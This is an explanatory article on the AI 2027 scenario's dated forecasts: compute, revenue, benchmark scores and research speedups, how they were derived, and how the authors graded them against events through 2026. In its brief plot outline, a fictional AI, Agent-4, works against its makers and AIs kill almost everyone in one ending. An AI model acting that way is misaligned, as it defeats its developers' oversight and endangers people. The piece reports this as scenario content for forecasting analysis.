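# Specific numbers in AI scenario forecasts and how they are checked as dates arrive

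## Dated AI scenarios and the quantities they state

A dated AI scenario is a forecast of artificial intelligence written as a story, with events and figures tied to particular months or years. The dates and figures allow anyone to check it, whereas a claim that AI companies will earn a great deal would fit almost any outcome. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave the leading AI company in their story annualized revenue of $18 billion for 2025. After the year ended, they compared this figure with the revenue of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was about $20 billion. They reported in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) that the prediction had been slightly too low.

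Dated AI scenarios existed before *AI 2027*. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, and in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander credits two other writers with earlier attempts. Alexander claimed that *AI 2027* was more detailed and had published models behind its numbers.

### AI 2027 in outline

Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI. Their stated aim was to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. In 2025, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use, while OpenBrain builds the largest data centers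 in the world. By early 2026 its AI, Agent-1, is speeding up its research, and by the end of that year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil. China steals the next model, Agent-2, in February 2027. In March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. AI systems then take over the rest of AI research, and the story reaches a superhuman AI researcher in August and artificial superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December. In October, with signs that Agent-4 is working against its makers, a committee of company and government representatives must vote on whether to keep using it. The scenario has an ending for each choice. If the race continues, the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, and if the company slows down, humans stay in control.

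### Why an author would commit to figures

Dated scenarios state quantities partly for accountability. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that when people make concrete predictions and others disagree publicly, everyone can work out years later who was right. To *resolve* a prediction is to settle from evidence whether, or how far, it came true, which is hard if the prediction has no date or quantity. AI Futures Project offered readers $100 for any error they found in its work. Its post *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* lists a bet at even stakes of $100, with a named judge, on whether AI will reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. In the same post, the organization complains that most of the bets on offer came down to whether AI would start to improve itself explosively in 2027 or 2028. Figures for revenue or test scores in 2025 and 2026 at least let the two sides settle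 some disagreements sooner.

In an interview with Filan, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave other reasons for writing a concrete story. Critics can point to the step they think would not happen, and people who agree with the story can use it to decide what to work on. A wide audience will also read a story to the end, but would not finish an abstract argument.

Lifland acknowledged, though, that every specific added to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true. The authors had to choose particular goals for their fictional AIs, and he recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Choosing the most likely event at each point can also make a story unrealistically calm. Lifland's example was a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A story that follows the most likely course each month never includes the event, but the chance that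 it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The authors therefore tried to get the large matters right (the overall timing, whether the AIs are misaligned, how far governments step in) and filled in the rest with specifics they knew to be improbable.

### The four kinds of figure

Most of the checkable numbers in *AI 2027* concern computing power, money, benchmark scores or the speed of AI research. The table gives one pair of numbers for each, from Kokotajlo and colleagues and, for revenue, from the AI Futures Project's later grading.

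| Kind of figure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train one model | 10²⁷ FLOP, late 2025 | 10²⁸ FLOP, once new data centers are running |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion, 2025 | $55 billion, 2026 |
| Score on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks | 65%, mid-2025 | 80%, early 2026 |
| Speed of algorithmic progress, relative to work without AI | 1.5 times, early 2026 | 3 times, January 2027 |

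A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and the authors estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks used to compare different systems. On the OSWorld benchmark, the authors estimate that a typical skilled person who is not an expert scores about 70%.

Annualized revenue, also called run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A fast-growing company that takes in $1.5 billion in one month has annualized revenue of $18 billion, though it may have taken in far less over the previous twelve months.

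Effective compute combines hardware and software gains in one measure. Lifland described it to Filan as the computing power used to train the leading AI, multiplied by a factor for more efficient algorithms and data. If a developer uses ten times as much computing power as before and its new algorithms get three times as much out of each operation, effective compute rises thirtyfold.

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon to measure AI ability on software tasks. The horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI that succeeds at half of the tasks that take such a person two hours has a 50% time horizon of two hours, even if it finishes them in minutes. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because AI systems fail more often as tasks get longer.

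The authors' dates depend heavily on METR's time horizons. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, includes a method that extends METR's trend to estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive. The project's later model still uses time horizons, but to set how much effective compute a similar milestone requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls that milestone Automated Coder and defines it as an AI that the leading company would choose to keep for coding over its human software engineers if it could have only one.

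### Faster coding and faster research

The scenario's course through 2027 depends on the difference between two easily confused terms, coding uplift and the AI research and development (R&D) progress multiplier. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI tools speed up software engineers. With an uplift of 2x, engineers finish in one week the programming that would otherwise take two. The AI R&D progress multiplier is the factor by which AI speeds up overall algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

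The multiplier covers all of research, including the time experiments take to run. Suppose a project needs five days of programming and then five days of waiting for experiments on scarce chips. AI that doubles the speed of programming cuts the project from ten days to seven and a half, a speedup of 1.33x. AI Futures Project describes this effect in its grading. Technical staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported a median coding uplift of 2x in a survey. AI Futures Project inferred a much lower figure for AI research as a whole, because limited computing power holds research back.

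Kokotajlo and colleagues caution that the multiplier is a relative speed, so it does not remove limits on progress. If human researchers would have reached diminishing returns after five to ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100x reach them after 18 to 37 days. The multiplier also excludes growth in computing power, which Kokotajlo and colleagues say supplies about half of ordinary AI progress. When OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 10x in mid-2027, computing power is still growing at its normal rate. Half of progress then runs ten times as fast and the other half as before, which averages to 5.5x, and they put the total at about 5x.

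### The most likely year and the median year

The title of *AI 2027* invites the reading that its authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. What they believed is easier to state with two words from statistics. The mode of a forecast is the single most likely date. The median is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. The two separate when a distribution is skewed to the right, that is, when it has a long tail of late dates. AI forecasts tend to have this shape, since an event that has not happened yet can come only a little sooner than expected but may come decades later. An invented example:

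| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 20% | 55% |
| 2029 | 13% | 68% |
| 2030 | 10% | 78% |
| Later, spread over many years | 22% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, because no other year has a higher chance. The median is 2028, the year in which the running total passes 50%. A forecaster with these beliefs can call 2027 the most likely year for the event and still think there is a 65% chance that it comes later.

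When work on *AI 2027* began in 2024, Kokotajlo's median for an explosive speedup of AI research was 2027, but it had moved to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten. The scenario kept the earlier date because 2027 was still his mode, the single most likely year, and, Alexander admits, because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Lifland told Filan that his own median for broadly superhuman AI was around 2031, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the same year for him. Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case, meaning that about four in five outcomes would be slower.

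From the start, the claim in Alexander's post was much weaker than a prediction for 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's site "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that 2027 was their modal year and their medians were somewhat later.

### Write, wait, compare, adjust

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the story's figures to measure the pace of real events, so checking them against the calendar is useful even if the authors thought a later date more likely than not. They describe the method in four steps in the grading that AI Futures Project published in February 2026. A forecaster first writes a detailed, concrete trajectory of the future, then waits. Next, the forecaster checks whether events are roughly on the trajectory or veering off in another direction and, if they are roughly on it, estimates how fast reality is moving compared with the story. Last,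 the forecaster makes the forecast for the remaining years correspondingly faster or slower.

They express the result of the comparison as a pace of progress. At 1x reality is on schedule, at 2x it moves twice as fast as the story, and at 0.5x half as fast. The simplest adjustment is to stretch the calendar. From publication in April 2025 to the superhuman coder of March 2027 the scenario allows 23 months. At a pace of 0.5x the same stretch takes 46 months, and the milestone moves to February 2029. (The first grading put the real pace, on the quantitative predictions, at roughly 65%.)

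The authors also expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow over the coming years, so they moved the adjusted dates later. They present the method as an addition to their other ways of forecasting, which seems right, because the pace calculated in the third step is meaningful only while the world is still following the scenario's path. The early figures are only limited evidence of that. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their numbers for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends in straight lines, whereas from 2027 the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, which they call inherently much less predictable. A company's revenue in 2025 is therefore evidence about the trends but little evidence about the speedup. The authors guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

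## How the figures in AI 2027 were derived

The AI Futures Project published five supplements with AI 2027, on computing power, timelines, takeoff (the passage from automated coding to superintelligence), AI goals and security. Some of the scenario's numbers came from these supplements, while others were in the scenario first and are explained in the supplements.

### Drafting and redrafting

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo. He told Filan that Larsen joined about six months later, that Dean worked part-time on the compute and security forecasts, and that Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they were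 not steering toward any particular ending. They finished the race ending first, then wrote the more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a scenario, and on comments from more than 100 people.

The compute figures in *AI 2027* are the output of a model. The team did much of this work early and used the results directly in the story. According to Lifland, they could also adjust a compute number later without disturbing the plot. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the main events to 2028 or halving the speed of the takeoff would have required extensive rewriting. The takeoff forecast helped the team space the milestones, but otherwise these two supplements mainly explain the team's reasoning. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) takes as given a superhuman coder in March 2027,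 a date the team had already settled on and judged plausible, and estimates a median of about one year from there to superintelligence.

On the scenario's website, a dashboard beside the text shows running values that update as the reader scrolls. Many of the checkable numbers appear only in the dashboard, the footnotes or the supplements.

### The main dated figures

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) set out OpenBrain's training runs and revenue year by year. The table combines its values with those from the scenario and its footnotes, and with some that the authors restated when they graded the scenario. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real software bugs, Cybench tests hacking, and RE-Bench tests AI research engineering. The authors equate a RE-Bench score of 1.3 with the performance of top human experts given eight hours.

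| Quantity | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Stated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to train OpenBrain's newest model | 10²⁷ FLOP (Agent-0, May) | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (Agent-1, February) | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP (Agent-2, March) | Dean |
| OpenBrain's revenue over the year | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion | Dean |
| OpenBrain's annualized revenue | $18 billion | $55 billion | – | AI Futures Project |
| OpenBrain's valuation | $500 billion (June) | $2.5 trillion | – | AI Futures Project |
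| OSWorld score | 65% (middle of year) | 80% (early) | – | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 85% (middle of year) | – | – | AI Futures Project |
| Cybench score | – | 85% (early) | – | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| RE-Bench score | – | 1.3 (early) | – | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| AI R&D progress multiplier | – | 1.5x (early) | 3x (January), 4x (March), 10x (middle of year), 25x (August), 50x (September) | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
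| China's share of AI compute | – | 12% (early) | 10% (August) | Kokotajlo and colleagues |

In a footnote in the scenario, OpenBrain's valuation also reaches $1 trillion during 2025. The authors' grading includes a multiplier of 1.9x for the end of 2026.

### From chip production to OpenBrain's computing power

Dean measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing power of a single Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2024. He excludes chips less than about a quarter as efficient as the H100. He estimates that the world had 10 million H100e in March 2025 and would have 100 million by December 2027.

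The growth comes from better chips and more of them. Dean projects that chip efficiency will grow by a factor of 1.35 a year and the quantity produced by 1.65, for combined growth of about 2.25 times a year. For efficiency, he extends a historical trend from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, and checks it against Nvidia's plans. He expects the company's Rubin chip, in wide use by 2027, to perform six times as many operations per second as the H100 on about 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5-fold gain per unit of silicon in three years, which matches growth of 1.35 times a year (1.35³ ≈ 2.5).

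Dean bases his estimate of chip production on the scarcest input. Silicon wafers are plentiful, since AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. The limits are advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory itself. Capacity for both was reportedly growing about 2.5 times in 2024, but the leading suppliers planned growth of only about 1.6 times a year after that. Dean expects them to beat their plans and double capacity every year. He then divides by 1.2 because the chips are getting harder to make, which gives growth of about 1.65 times a year. This is close to the rate the suppliers had announced because his two adjustments nearly cancel out.

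If 10 million H100e grow 2.25 times a year, they reach about 93 million after two and three-quarter years, in December 2027. Dean's table reaches 100 million, partly because he expects AI-assisted chip design to raise efficiency slightly above its trend in 2027. The forecast of the world's chips therefore already includes a little of the scenario's AI speedup.

The estimate of OpenBrain's share of compute starts with OpenAI. Reports of the company's costs implied that it rented an average of 250,000 H100s during 2024, and Dean estimates 460,000 at the end of the year, about 5% of the world's 8.5 million H100e. (A later estimate for 2024, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, is 386,000.) He expects the leader's share to grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, reaching 15% to 20% by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives this assumption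 some support, with evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

If the world's stock of compute grows 2.25 times a year and the leader's share grows 1.5 times, the leader's compute grows about 3.4 times a year. Over the three years from the end of 2024, it grows by a factor of 39, from 460,000 H100e to 18 million. This is within the range of 15 to 20 million that Dean gives for December 2027.

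His numbers for Agent-1 illustrate the last step, from a stock of chips to a training run. While OpenBrain trains the model, from July 2025 to February 2026, the world has 18 million H100e. OpenBrain uses 9% of them and devotes 40% of its share to training, which makes about 650,000 H100e. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which Dean's budget assumes companies achieve about 30% in practice. Eight months is 2.1 × 10⁷ seconds, so:

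650,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 2.1 × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Dean calls his forecasts of the world's stock of compute and its distribution uncertain but informed, and he describes his division of one company's compute among its uses as a best guess. The figures for training runs depend on all three estimates. AI 2027 also seems to have transferred one number incorrectly. A footnote in the scenario credits OpenBrain's project with 100 million H100e in September 2027, but Dean's supplement gives that figure for the whole world's stock in December 2027.

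### Revenue, scores, shares and dates

The revenue forecast rests on much less evidence. Dean starts with OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, a fourfold rise, and assumes that growth slows gradually. Growth factors of 3.5, 3.2 and 3.1 produce $14 billion, $45 billion and $140 billion. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, instead examined how quickly the fastest-growing companies had gone from $1 billion to $100 billion. That time had been getting shorter, and if OpenBrain did it in four years, it would set a record in line with the trend. FutureSearch also estimated which kinds of AI agent customers would want and what they would pay.

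For RE-Bench, AI Futures Project fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far, the latest of which was about 0.6. The curve passes 1.5, which the project treats as saturation, in 2026, and the scenario's score of 1.3 in early 2026 is consistent with it. To fit the curve, the project had to guess the highest achievable score. It assumed about 2.0, and changing that by 0.25 moves the saturation date by around half a year.

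Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated China's share by adding up separate sources of supply. They expected China to gain about 450,000 H100 equivalents through smuggling, 800,000 from Huawei's production and 250,000 from legal imports within a year, which would double its stock to 3 million. Dean's yearly totals imply a world stock of about 27 million in mid-2026. China's 3 million would be 11% of that, close to the 12% given in the scenario.

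AI 2027 bases the date of the superhuman coder partly on METR's time horizons. For later milestones, it estimates how long each step would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortens that time using the AI R&D progress multiplier. The median estimate for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher is 3.5 years, or 42 months, of human work. The step would take 8.4 months at a constant multiplier of 5x and under two months at 25x. AI 2027 assumes that the multiplier rises exponentially from 5x to 25x during the step, which gives about four months, compared with five in the scenario's story.

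### What makes a figure gradeable

To grade a figure, a reader needs its metric, unit, date and starting value, and a source for checking the result. Forecasters can easily leave out the starting value. *AI 2027* forecasts 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. That is a rise of 13 points from 72%, which AI Futures Project later used as the score at publication. From 65%, the rise would be 20 points, and the same result would earn a different grade.

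Checking the revenue forecast also depends on which metric is used. Dean's $45 billion for 2026 is OpenBrain's revenue for the whole year. Elsewhere in the supplement he expects annualized revenue of $50 billion by the end of 2026, and the authors' grading gives $55 billion. If revenue grows steadily by 3.2 times a year, annualized revenue in late December is about 1.7 times the year's total, so $45 billion would correspond to about $76 billion. These forecasts are not quite consistent, and a grader must choose one.

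Three statements from *AI 2027* fare very differently against the five conditions:

| Condition | Agents score 65% on OSWorld | AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster | The best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Benchmark score | Speed of progress with AI, relative to speed without it | Subscription price |
| Unit | Percent | Multiple | Dollars a month |
| Date | Mid-2025 | Early 2026 | Mid-2025 |
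| Starting value | 38% | An estimate that the authors later lowered | $200 and $500 |
| Source | Published test results | No direct one | Price lists |

The OSWorld forecast is the best of the three. Its footnote gives as the starting value the score of Operator, then OpenAI's computer-using agent, and anyone can look up the results. Only the date is imprecise. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes "mid-2025" as fairly ambiguous and finds only two quantitative predictions in the scenario's first chapter, the scores on OSWorld and SWE-bench.

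Kokotajlo and colleagues define the research multiplier carefully, but nobody can observe the same company doing the same research without AI. Graders have to infer the multiplier from surveys and experiments, and the starting value is as uncertain as the forecast. The authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025 by the time they graded this prediction. One of the graders explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the prediction scored poorly mostly because of this revision. Their view of how fast the speedup was growing had changed much less.

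The statement about prices is the weak one, even though it meets all five conditions. According to a footnote in the scenario, OpenAI's most expensive plan already cost $200 a month and the coding agent Devin $500. The prediction was therefore true on the day of publication and would stay true unless prices collapsed within a few months. An online tracker had credited the scenario with 100% accuracy, but according to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, the items it had resolved were obvious, very general or already true. A figure has to be able to turn out wrong, and the quickest way to check this is to compare it with its starting value.

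### Who is OpenBrain?

The authors imagined OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it. With a lead that long, it would have been clear which real company to check the figures against. When AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025, it estimated that the actual leader was zero to two months ahead. It used OpenAI's revenue and valuation for the comparison. A reader commented under the post that the authors had not said which company was in the lead, and asked how they could grade that prediction.

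A grader can follow one company throughout or use whichever company leads on each measure. The second method never gives lower values than the first, so it can make the world look closer to the scenario when progress has been slower than forecast. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably led on compute in 2025, so there may not have been a single leader on that measure.

OpenAI is the most defensible match because Dean's starting values for revenue and compute are OpenAI's. For illustration, he assumed that OpenAI would still lead in 2027, though he added that his projections could apply to any of the top one to three companies. If Google or Meta took the lead, he would count only the revenue and costs of its AI work, as if that were a separate company. The valuation forecast can't be adjusted this way, because investors value Google as a whole, including its search and advertising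 business, and its AI work has no separate market price.

### One assumption, many figures

The figures also depend on one another. In Dean's forecast, revenue in the tens of billions justifies the new data centers, and the data centers make larger training runs possible. The resulting AIs attract more paying customers and take over more of the research. If the leader's share of the world's compute had stayed at 5%, OpenBrain would have 5 million H100e at the end of 2027, a quarter to a third of Dean's figure. Since he allots fixed percentages to training, experiments and running AI researchers, the compute for each would shrink by the same factor.

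Halving the assumed multiplier would also delay every later milestone. If it rose from 2.5x to 12.5x between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher, rather than from 5x to 25x, that step would take about eight months instead of four. The AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate of how much AI will speed up research before coding is fully automated. This is a significant part of why its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation about three to five years later than its earlier model did.

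This dependence makes a list of correct or incorrect figures look like more evidence than it is. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions in the authors' first grading concern compute, so a single wrong growth rate could count against the scenario several times. (They preferred to average by category because they regard compute as less central than other areas.) Scenarios can also depend on each other. The *Compute Forecast* of Europe 2031, a later scenario, draws heavily on Dean's projections, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation of either.

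Lifland told Filan that the team aimed to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. So much detail makes the whole story much less likely to be right. Ten independent figures, each with a 70% chance of being about right, would all be about right less than 3% of the time. The figures in *AI 2027* tend to be right or wrong together, so the chance that all of them hold and the chance that many fail at once are both higher than they would be if the figures were independent.

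Lifland said the team never worked out in detail what balance it was aiming for. Looking back, he thought they had probably included too few drastic events, though each additional one would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

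## Measuring how fast reality moves against the scenario

AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* in February and August 2026. Each time, it calculated the pace of progress relative to the scenario for each figure it could check, averaged the results, and used the average to adjust the scenario's later dates. It estimated that progress was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace in February and 70% to 90% in August. These estimates depend on how the graders averaged and which predictions they counted. Changing the pace from 65% to 75% makes the projected date of automated coding about four months earlier.

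### The calculation

A pace compares two spans of time, both counted from publication in April 2025. If a metric reaches some level after S months in the scenario and after R months in reality, then:

pace = S ÷ R

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI had reached that value by October, six months after publication, so by this measure its valuation grew about one third (2 ÷ 6) as fast as in the scenario.

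Counting in whole months is imprecise over so short a period. Counting from the start of April to the end of June would give three months and a pace of one half. The graders' own value for valuation was 44%, between the two estimates. An uncertainty of a few weeks will matter less as the spans get longer.

Often a metric has not reached the forecast level by the time of grading. The grader can then work out how long the scenario took to reach the actual level and divide that by the time that has really passed. This requires an assumption about the scenario's path between its stated figures. Suppose a score is 40 on publication, the scenario has it at 80 a year later, and the real score is then 60. If the scenario's score rises in a straight line, it passes 60 after six months and the pace is 0.5x. If it rises by a constant percentage each month, it passes 60 after seven months and the pace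 is nearly 0.6x. Constant percentage growth is the natural assumption for revenue or computing power, but for a test with a maximum score neither path is obviously right. AI Futures Project published a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction and how it resolved.

The measured pace also depends on the starting value. For the speedup of AI research, AI Futures Project compared its estimate for the end of 2025 with its original starting value, which it had since lowered, so the correction counted as slow progress. In a reply to a reader, it acknowledged that this arguably graded the scenario "unfairly harshly".

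### Fifteen predictions, one headline

The February grading covered 15 numerical predictions and used evidence up to the end of 2025. That excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out early in 2026, though the graders doubted that including them would have changed the result by much. They reported several averages:

| Method of averaging | Pace |
|---|---|
| By category of prediction | 58% to 66% |
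| Mean of the single predictions | 75% |
| Median of the single predictions | 84% |

The headline figure of 65% comes from the first row. Averaging the individual predictions would give the seven about computing power nearly half the weight. The graders did not want this, because most of their uncertainty about timelines is about how capable AI will be with a given amount of compute, and they can track capability directly. This is a good reason, since a forecaster could be exactly right about the supply of chips and badly wrong about when AI will automate coding.

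Compute growth was mostly on pace, so the graders' choice gave the lower, less flattering of the available headline numbers. If, for illustration, the seven compute predictions averaged 90%, the other eight must have averaged about 62% for all 15 to average 75%, and 62% is close to the published headline.

The median of 84% means that at least eight of the 15 predictions were at 84% or faster. A few very slow ones pulled the mean down to 75%. Reading 65% as the speed of a typical prediction would therefore make most of them look slower than they were.

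The result of averaging by category can depend on how the graders define the categories. They put revenue and valuation in one category, which came out at about 80%, although valuation was at 44% and revenue was ahead of schedule. If they had separated the two, each would have counted as a full category, and the median across categories could have changed.

### From a pace to a date

In a footnote to the August regrade, AI Futures Project gives the formula that turns a pace into a date. With years as decimals, it amounts to:

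date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ pace

In the formula, 2025.25 is the start of April 2025, when the scenario came out, and 2027 is the start of the year in which coding automation arrives in the story. They are 1.75 years, or 21 months, apart. The formula is for Automated Coder, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, which the scenario places in March 2027, 23 months after publication. The table applies the same arithmetic to both milestones.

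| Pace | Automated Coder (21 months in the scenario) | Superhuman coder (23 months in the scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | June 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | March 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2027 |

The choice between the category average and the median of single predictions therefore shifts the projected date by about seven months, and the choice of milestone shifts it by another two or three. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, took a pace of 65% to mean that Automated Coder would arrive in 2028, whereas the later formula gives December 2027. Rounding, or a calculation from the March milestone, could explain the difference.

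The same method can adjust the scenario's later dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027 and ends 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would end 51 months after publication and last about 18 months instead of 12, running from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The February graders then used the AI Futures Model, their simulation of AI progress, to account for slower growth in compute and research staff. They first ran it without this slowdown, choosing settings that made the takeoff happen on the stretched dates. They then added the slowdown and kept the other settings the same. This moved the start about half a year later and the end about a year later, giving a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up the design of chips and other hardware, which would shorten the takeoff.

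The authors did not adopt this result as their forecast. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation at the time was 2029, later than the stretched scenario's mid-2028, but he expected the takeoff to last about one year instead of two. It makes sense to forecast the date of automation and the length of the takeoff separately, because they depend on different things. Until AI can automate coding, progress depends mainly on human researchers and the growth of computing power. During the takeoff, it depends on how much AI speeds up research, and a company that automates coding later will have more chips for that research. Slow progress in 2025 is therefore weak evidence for a slow takeoff.

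A pace below 1x also matched the authors' expectations. Astral Codex Ten had already given Kokotajlo's median for an explosive speedup as 2028, which by the formula means a pace between 47% and 64%. At 65%, before any adjustment for slower growth, progress was slower than in the scenario but slightly faster than its lead author's median implied.

### The August 2026 regrade

Six months later, the graders estimated the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. Kokotajlo used 75% in his forecast. With that figure, the formula gives the start of August 2027 for Automated Coder, which the graders describe as mid-2027.

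After the first grading, the graders dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. They did not evaluate the compute budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, because they had too little data. They also separately estimated how much publicly available and internal AI models speed up research, whereas the first grading had used one estimate for both.

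Dropping predictions can change the score even when nothing in the world has changed. For example, four categories with paces of 20%, 60%, 90% and 100% have a mean of 68%, which rises to 83% without the slowest. This may have happened in August, when the graders dropped the mid-2025 forecast for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, one of the clear misses. But they also removed compute predictions, which had been mostly on pace, so the net effect is hard to guess. Dropping old items can be justified, because a score fixed in mid-2025 carries no information about 2026 and would permanently lower the average. Still, finding out whether progress had sped up would require grading the same list at both dates.

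If the rise from 65% to 75% was real, recent progress was faster than either figure. At 65%, the world had covered about 5.9 months of the scenario in the nine months to the end of 2025. At 75%, it had covered 12.4 months of the scenario in the 16.5 months to mid-August 2026. The difference is 6.5 months of the scenario in 7.5 months of real time, a pace of about 87%. A forecaster who expected that pace to continue would put Automated Coder in June 2027, two months before the formula's date, because the formula always projects the average pace since publication.

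The scenario's forecast of public salience, or how prominent AI is in the public's mind, did very badly in the regrade. The graders resolved it with a survey that showed no progress, and they called the forecast "our biggest predictive error". They wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, because AI seemed to them much more salient than a year earlier. One reader objected that this impression comes mainly from people who already care about AI, and one of the authors agreed that anyone without other evidence should trust the survey.

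The miss counts against *AI 2027* as a description of the world. It is less clear that the miss should affect the predicted dates, because AI research does not slow down when the public ignores it. One author later suggested that the team should perhaps have excluded the item from the calculation, which would have raised the estimated pace.

Kokotajlo was struck that the 75% pace gave a date close to those from the project's three other methods, which extrapolate time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. In response, he moved his forecast for Automated Coder one month earlier. A small adjustment seems right because the methods overlap. The graders' comparison with the scenario also included time horizons, revenue and the speedup of AI research. Fast revenue growth, for instance, makes the date earlier under both the revenue method and the grading.

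### Grading the story

To check whether events are still roughly following the scenario, the authors comment on each part of its text. In February they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. The table gives the main verdicts from both gradings.

| What the scenario depicts | The graders' verdict |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025: companies advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Correct. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT agent showed it booking a trip, and such agents struggled to gain wide use. |
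| Mid-2025: coding agents begin to transform programming | Fairly accurate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue above $500 million by September. |
| Mid-2025: agents are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice | Broadly accurate. Coding agents were possibly a little more reliable than expected. |
| Late 2025: rivals are three to nine months behind the leader | Too large. The lead was zero to two months. |
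| Late 2025: the newest model is great at helping with AI research | Partly right. AI helped a lot with coding and less with other research work. |
| Late 2025: incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 no longer happen | Unclear, because of the "MechaHitler" episode. |
| Early 2026: AI automates much coding work | "Very on-point". |
| Mid-2026: China's government merges its AI projects and puts a high priority on compute | Apparently not fulfilled. |
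| Mid-2026: Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones | Basically right. |
| Mid-2026: OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hackers and insiders | Not reached. |

In the "MechaHitler" episode of July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted hate speech. The episode is hard to grade because a footnote in the scenario limits the prediction to incidents that users did not provoke, and users had provoked only some of Grok's behavior.

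These grades are less objective than the numerical ones. "Fairly accurate" and "basically right" have no fixed meaning, and the people who awarded the grades had also written the predictions. For example, they put the gap between Chinese and American models at about seven months in one version of the regrade and about four in another, and rated the prediction "basically right" in both.

Some of the correct predictions were also easy to make. *AI 2027* describes at length how companies train a model to follow a written specification of its behavior. The graders noted that this was already true when the scenario came out.

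In comments on the February grading, readers questioned other verdicts. One pointed out that the authors' own graph gives Agent-1 an 80% time horizon between a week and a month of work, far beyond any model then available. The reader asked how predictions about Agent-1 could then be mostly correct. The graders had compared Agent-1 with the best models available. This works for a general description, but it gives the scenario credit for a model whose central ability did not yet exist.

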